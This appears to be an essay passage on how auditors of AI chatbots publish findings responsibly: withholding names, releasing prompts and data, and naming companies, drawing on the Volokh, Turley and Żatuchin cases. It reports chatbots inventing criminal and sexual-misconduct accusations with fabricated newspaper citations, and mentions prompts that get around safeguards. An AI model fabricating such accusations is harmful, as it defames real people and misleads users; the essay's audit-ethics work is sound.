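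The claims Full Fact checked were already circulating, so a correction could reach people who might otherwise have believed them. An accusation that exists only in an auditor's files has misled nobody, and publishing it with the person's name creates the need for a correction. If ordinary users are already seeing the accusation, a correction is more useful, but the person named should decide whether to make one.

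Auditors who print a false claim should assume that people and machines will read it out of context, so the sentence that states the claim should also show that it is false. "ChatGPT invented a conviction for a man with no criminal record" is still clear when someone copies it by itself. If the report instead quotes a full paragraph of the chatbot's text and denies it two paragraphs later, someone can copy the accusation without the denial. The person's name and the accusation should also stay out of the headline and the web address.

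### Ways of withholding

Each way of protecting the person named takes something away from readers who want to check the audit:

| Method | What readers can still check | What they lose | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the name but keeping the reply | The wording and the invented sources | Whether the accusation is really false | Other details identify the person |
| Paraphrasing the reply | What kind of accusation it was | The exact wording, including any hedges | A distinctive detail survives |
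| Publishing one coded row per reply, without text | Rates, and differences between models | Whether the auditor coded each reply correctly | Someone reruns the prompt and gets the name |
| Publishing only totals | The overall rates | How much replies to the same prompt resembled each other | A small group gives someone away |
| Giving the full file to approved researchers | Everything, if they are approved | Other readers have to trust them | A leak, or unfair refusals |

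Paraphrasing works well when the content of the accusation isn't important to the argument, but badly when the wording is the evidence. Volokh's readers could see how ChatGPT supported its story with realistic newspaper quotations, and a summary would have shown this less convincingly. He could have printed one quotation with its identifying details removed and summarised the others.

Totals are safest when the groups are large. "One of 600 people" reveals very little, but a table showing one false accusation among three caretakers in a named town lets readers narrow the accused down to three men. If only totals are published, readers also can't correct for repeated replies to the same prompt.

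Controlled access keeps the most evidence, but it lets someone decide who may check the work. Volokh offered his transcript to researchers without stating any conditions, which was reasonable for one conversation. For hundreds of accusations, the auditor should set written terms that forbid copying the file or contacting the people in it, and someone outside the project should decide who qualifies for access. Otherwise the auditor could easily turn away the critics most likely to find an error.

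Most readers don't need to see the file if someone they trust has seen it. An outside checker could read a random sample of replies, confirm that the auditor coded them correctly and publish a short signed statement. On the day of the test, the auditor can also publish a cryptographic hash of the complete file, which is a short code that changes if even one letter of the file changes. The auditor can then prove later that nobody has edited the file. The auditor should hash the whole file rather than individual names, because anyone with a staff directory could calculate the hash of each name and look for a match.

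Auditors should normally publish only the number of home addresses and sexual images the system produced, even when the subject agreed to the test. They can add a description of the images if readers need one.

### How Żatuchin released his data

Żatuchin published one row for each of his 2,400 chatbot replies. Each row gives the prompt's market, category, city and language, the model, the number and types of sources the reply cited, and whether the reply named an individual. He also released all 120 prompts and the software that detected names. He withheld the text of the replies because it contained personal data about people who had not provided it.

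Readers can recompute nearly all his results from these files, except the make-up of his LinkedIn list and the set of names he used to check the matching in Polish. But they can't read the replies to judge whether each one named a person or a firm, which was one of the hardest parts of the study.

Żatuchin gave pseudonyms to the 26 people from his list whom the models named. The cited sources could still identify them, since an estate agent's website often has her name in its address, so he also masked 66 web addresses, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of all citations. He masked them in every reply, whether or not it named anyone, so that readers couldn't infer from a masked address that the reply contained a name.

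This worked for the data as a whole but not for the Baltic states, where replies with a masked address were 2.7 times as likely as others to name someone. That difference doesn't identify anybody, but it shows that a safeguard can look sound overall and still leave a clue in a smaller group. Żatuchin found the problem by testing for it, and reported it.

Publishing the prompts is a bigger risk, because anyone can run them again and see whom the models name. Żatuchin measured how often a given prompt brought up the same person, and the median was 5 per cent of calls. At that rate, a reader who runs the prompt 59 times has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the name at least once, if the calls are independent.

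Żatuchin's 2,400 calls cost about $24, or one cent each, so 59 calls would cost about 60 cents. Half of the cases, those at or above the median, would take 59 calls or fewer. The reader would still have to work out which name in the replies belongs to which pseudonym, and the models may change before anyone tries.

Żatuchin accepts this risk because the alternative was to withhold his results on how often the same few people come up and whether the models agree. This is a fair decision for a study of recommendations, where identifying someone reveals that a chatbot recommended them. The same release would be much harder to defend if the rows recorded accusations, because anyone who reran the prompts could recover a name and would generate the accusation again. An auditor could leave out the pseudonyms and publish only how many accusations each anonymous person received, without linking these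 counts to particular prompts.

### Whether to publish the prompts

Readers need to see the prompts to judge how much of an accusation came from the auditor. Because Volokh published the exact question that produced the accusation against Turley, critics could object to its wording, and The Washington Post could discover that Bing had the same problem.

Publishing the question also led more people to run it. The College Fix's *ChatGPT makes up stories to accuse professors of sexual misconduct* describes putting the same question to ChatGPT and getting five accusations against professors, with citations attributed to real newspapers. Each such check can name new people, who have no say in being included. Still, by repeating the question, the outlet confirmed that Volokh's result wasn't a fluke.

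Auditors can get most of this benefit with less risk by publishing a template with a blank where the name goes and inviting readers to test it on themselves or on volunteers. A prompt without a name can still single people out if it is about a small group, such as caretakers in one town, so the published version should leave out the town.

Publishing prompts that get around a safeguard helps people who want the harmful output. The auditor can instead describe the general method, publish how often it worked, and give the exact prompts only to the developer and approved researchers. For an image generator that undresses people, a detailed description alone may be enough to copy the method, so the success rate may be all the auditor can safely publish.

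Oremus wrote that he generally isn't keen on stories about making an AI say something bad, because someone who tries hard enough probably can. He thought this case was different because so many people were using chatbots for research. The same reasoning can help an auditor decide which prompts to print in full. A neutral question that ordinary users might type is the most informative to publish and the least useful to an abuser.

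### Naming the company

Hiring audits traditionally kept employers anonymous. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, the economists Kline, Rose and Walters departed from this tradition in stages. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, applying for up to 125 jobs at each company, every one in a different county. They spread the jobs out partly so that the same manager was unlikely to handle several of them, and the results would reflect the company's practices rather than one person's prejudice.

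The researchers concluded that 23 companies discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that allowed for about one of the 23 to be wrongly included. They first published these results in 2021 without naming the companies. According to Thatcher Law (2021), they briefed the US Department of Labor and planned to release the names after further statistical tests.

Kline, Rose and Walters named the companies three years later, in *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). They note that official investigations are slow and costly, and that many companies still break the rules after paying a fine. They thought employees, customers and company leaders might respond faster if these groups had the information. They also wanted to draw attention to companies that treated applicants fairly, as Kline explains in WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to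 U.S. Jobs*. While the list was anonymous, those companies got no credit and remained under the same suspicion as the others.

The researchers used the intervening years to develop a cautious way of ranking the companies. For any two companies, they could say which discriminated more or call it a tie. They counted a wrong ranking as four times as bad as a right one was good. Suppose a right answer is worth λ, a wrong one costs 1 and a tie is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the first company really is worse, ranking it as worse beats calling a tie when

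λ*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 1/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1/4, the researchers needed to be at least 80 per cent sure. This rule sorted 97 companies into only three grades, with an expected 3.9 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. Companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants about 24 per cent more often than Black ones, and those with the best grade about 3 per cent more often. The researchers stressed that a bad grade did not show that a company had broken the law.

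An auditor who compares chatbots can use the same rule. Suppose the auditor asks two chatbots one neutral question about each of 300 volunteers, and the first makes five false accusations while the second makes three. If the replies are independent and the auditor had no earlier reason to suspect either chatbot, the probability that the first is really worse is about 75 per cent, so the auditor should report a tie. With six accusations against two, the probability rises to about 91 per cent, and the auditor can rank them.

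The case for naming the company is even stronger in a chatbot audit, because users can switch to a safer product. A report that mentions only "a leading chatbot" casts suspicion on every developer and puts little pressure on the one responsible. The auditor should therefore name the company, the model and its version, unless the auditor and the company have agreed on a short delay so that the company can fix the problem.

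Companies can sue for libel too, although in England a business has to show serious financial loss. The wording should stay close to the evidence, because "produced a false accusation in 6 of 300 replies in May" is much easier to defend than "routinely defames people".

The reasons for naming a company mostly don't apply to individuals. In J-PAL's interview *Documenting systemic patterns of employment discrimination in the United States*, Kline and his co-authors say that similar experiments could measure the biases of particular managers or employees, but that doing this within ethical guidelines is a major challenge. Unlike the managers in such a study, the caretaker in a chatbot audit made none of the decisions being measured.

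### When to name the person

The best reason to name someone is that they want to be named, as Turley did when he went public. His column mentions that ChatGPT appeared to have invented accusations against two other law professors, but leaves out their names. An auditor with one willing subject should likewise leave out the names of everyone else in the results.

A person's agreement should cover the actual text. The auditor should show them the draft, explain that search engines and chatbots may repeat it, and let them withdraw until the day of publication. After that, withdrawing may not help much, since other sites can copy the story within hours. Turley couldn't have foreseen that Bing would cite his denial as evidence against him, or that ChatGPT would later refuse to write his name, but auditors can now warn people about both.

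Publishing a name also lets readers check the facts. They could confirm for themselves that Turley had never taught at the university in ChatGPT's story and that the newspaper article didn't exist. For R.R., whose name Volokh withheld, they have to take his word for it or ask him for the transcript. Being open to this kind of checking is especially useful for an auditor with no established reputation, but an outside checker can provide most of the same benefit without exposing anyone.

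Some corrections have to name the person they concern. People who had read that Ashley MacIsaac was a sex offender needed to learn that the claim about him was false, and an article about "a Canadian musician" would not have told them. Similarly, if chatbots are giving voters a false account of a candidate's record shortly before an election, an auditor has to say which candidate. Neither example justifies naming someone when only the auditor has seen the accusation against them.

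Public figures don't always want a correction, and the auditor may have to decide without their agreement. If a candidate doesn't want to draw attention to a false claim about her voting record, the auditor can still have good reason to publish it, because voters may be relying on it. If the claim is about her health or her children, her refusal should normally be enough to keep her name out.
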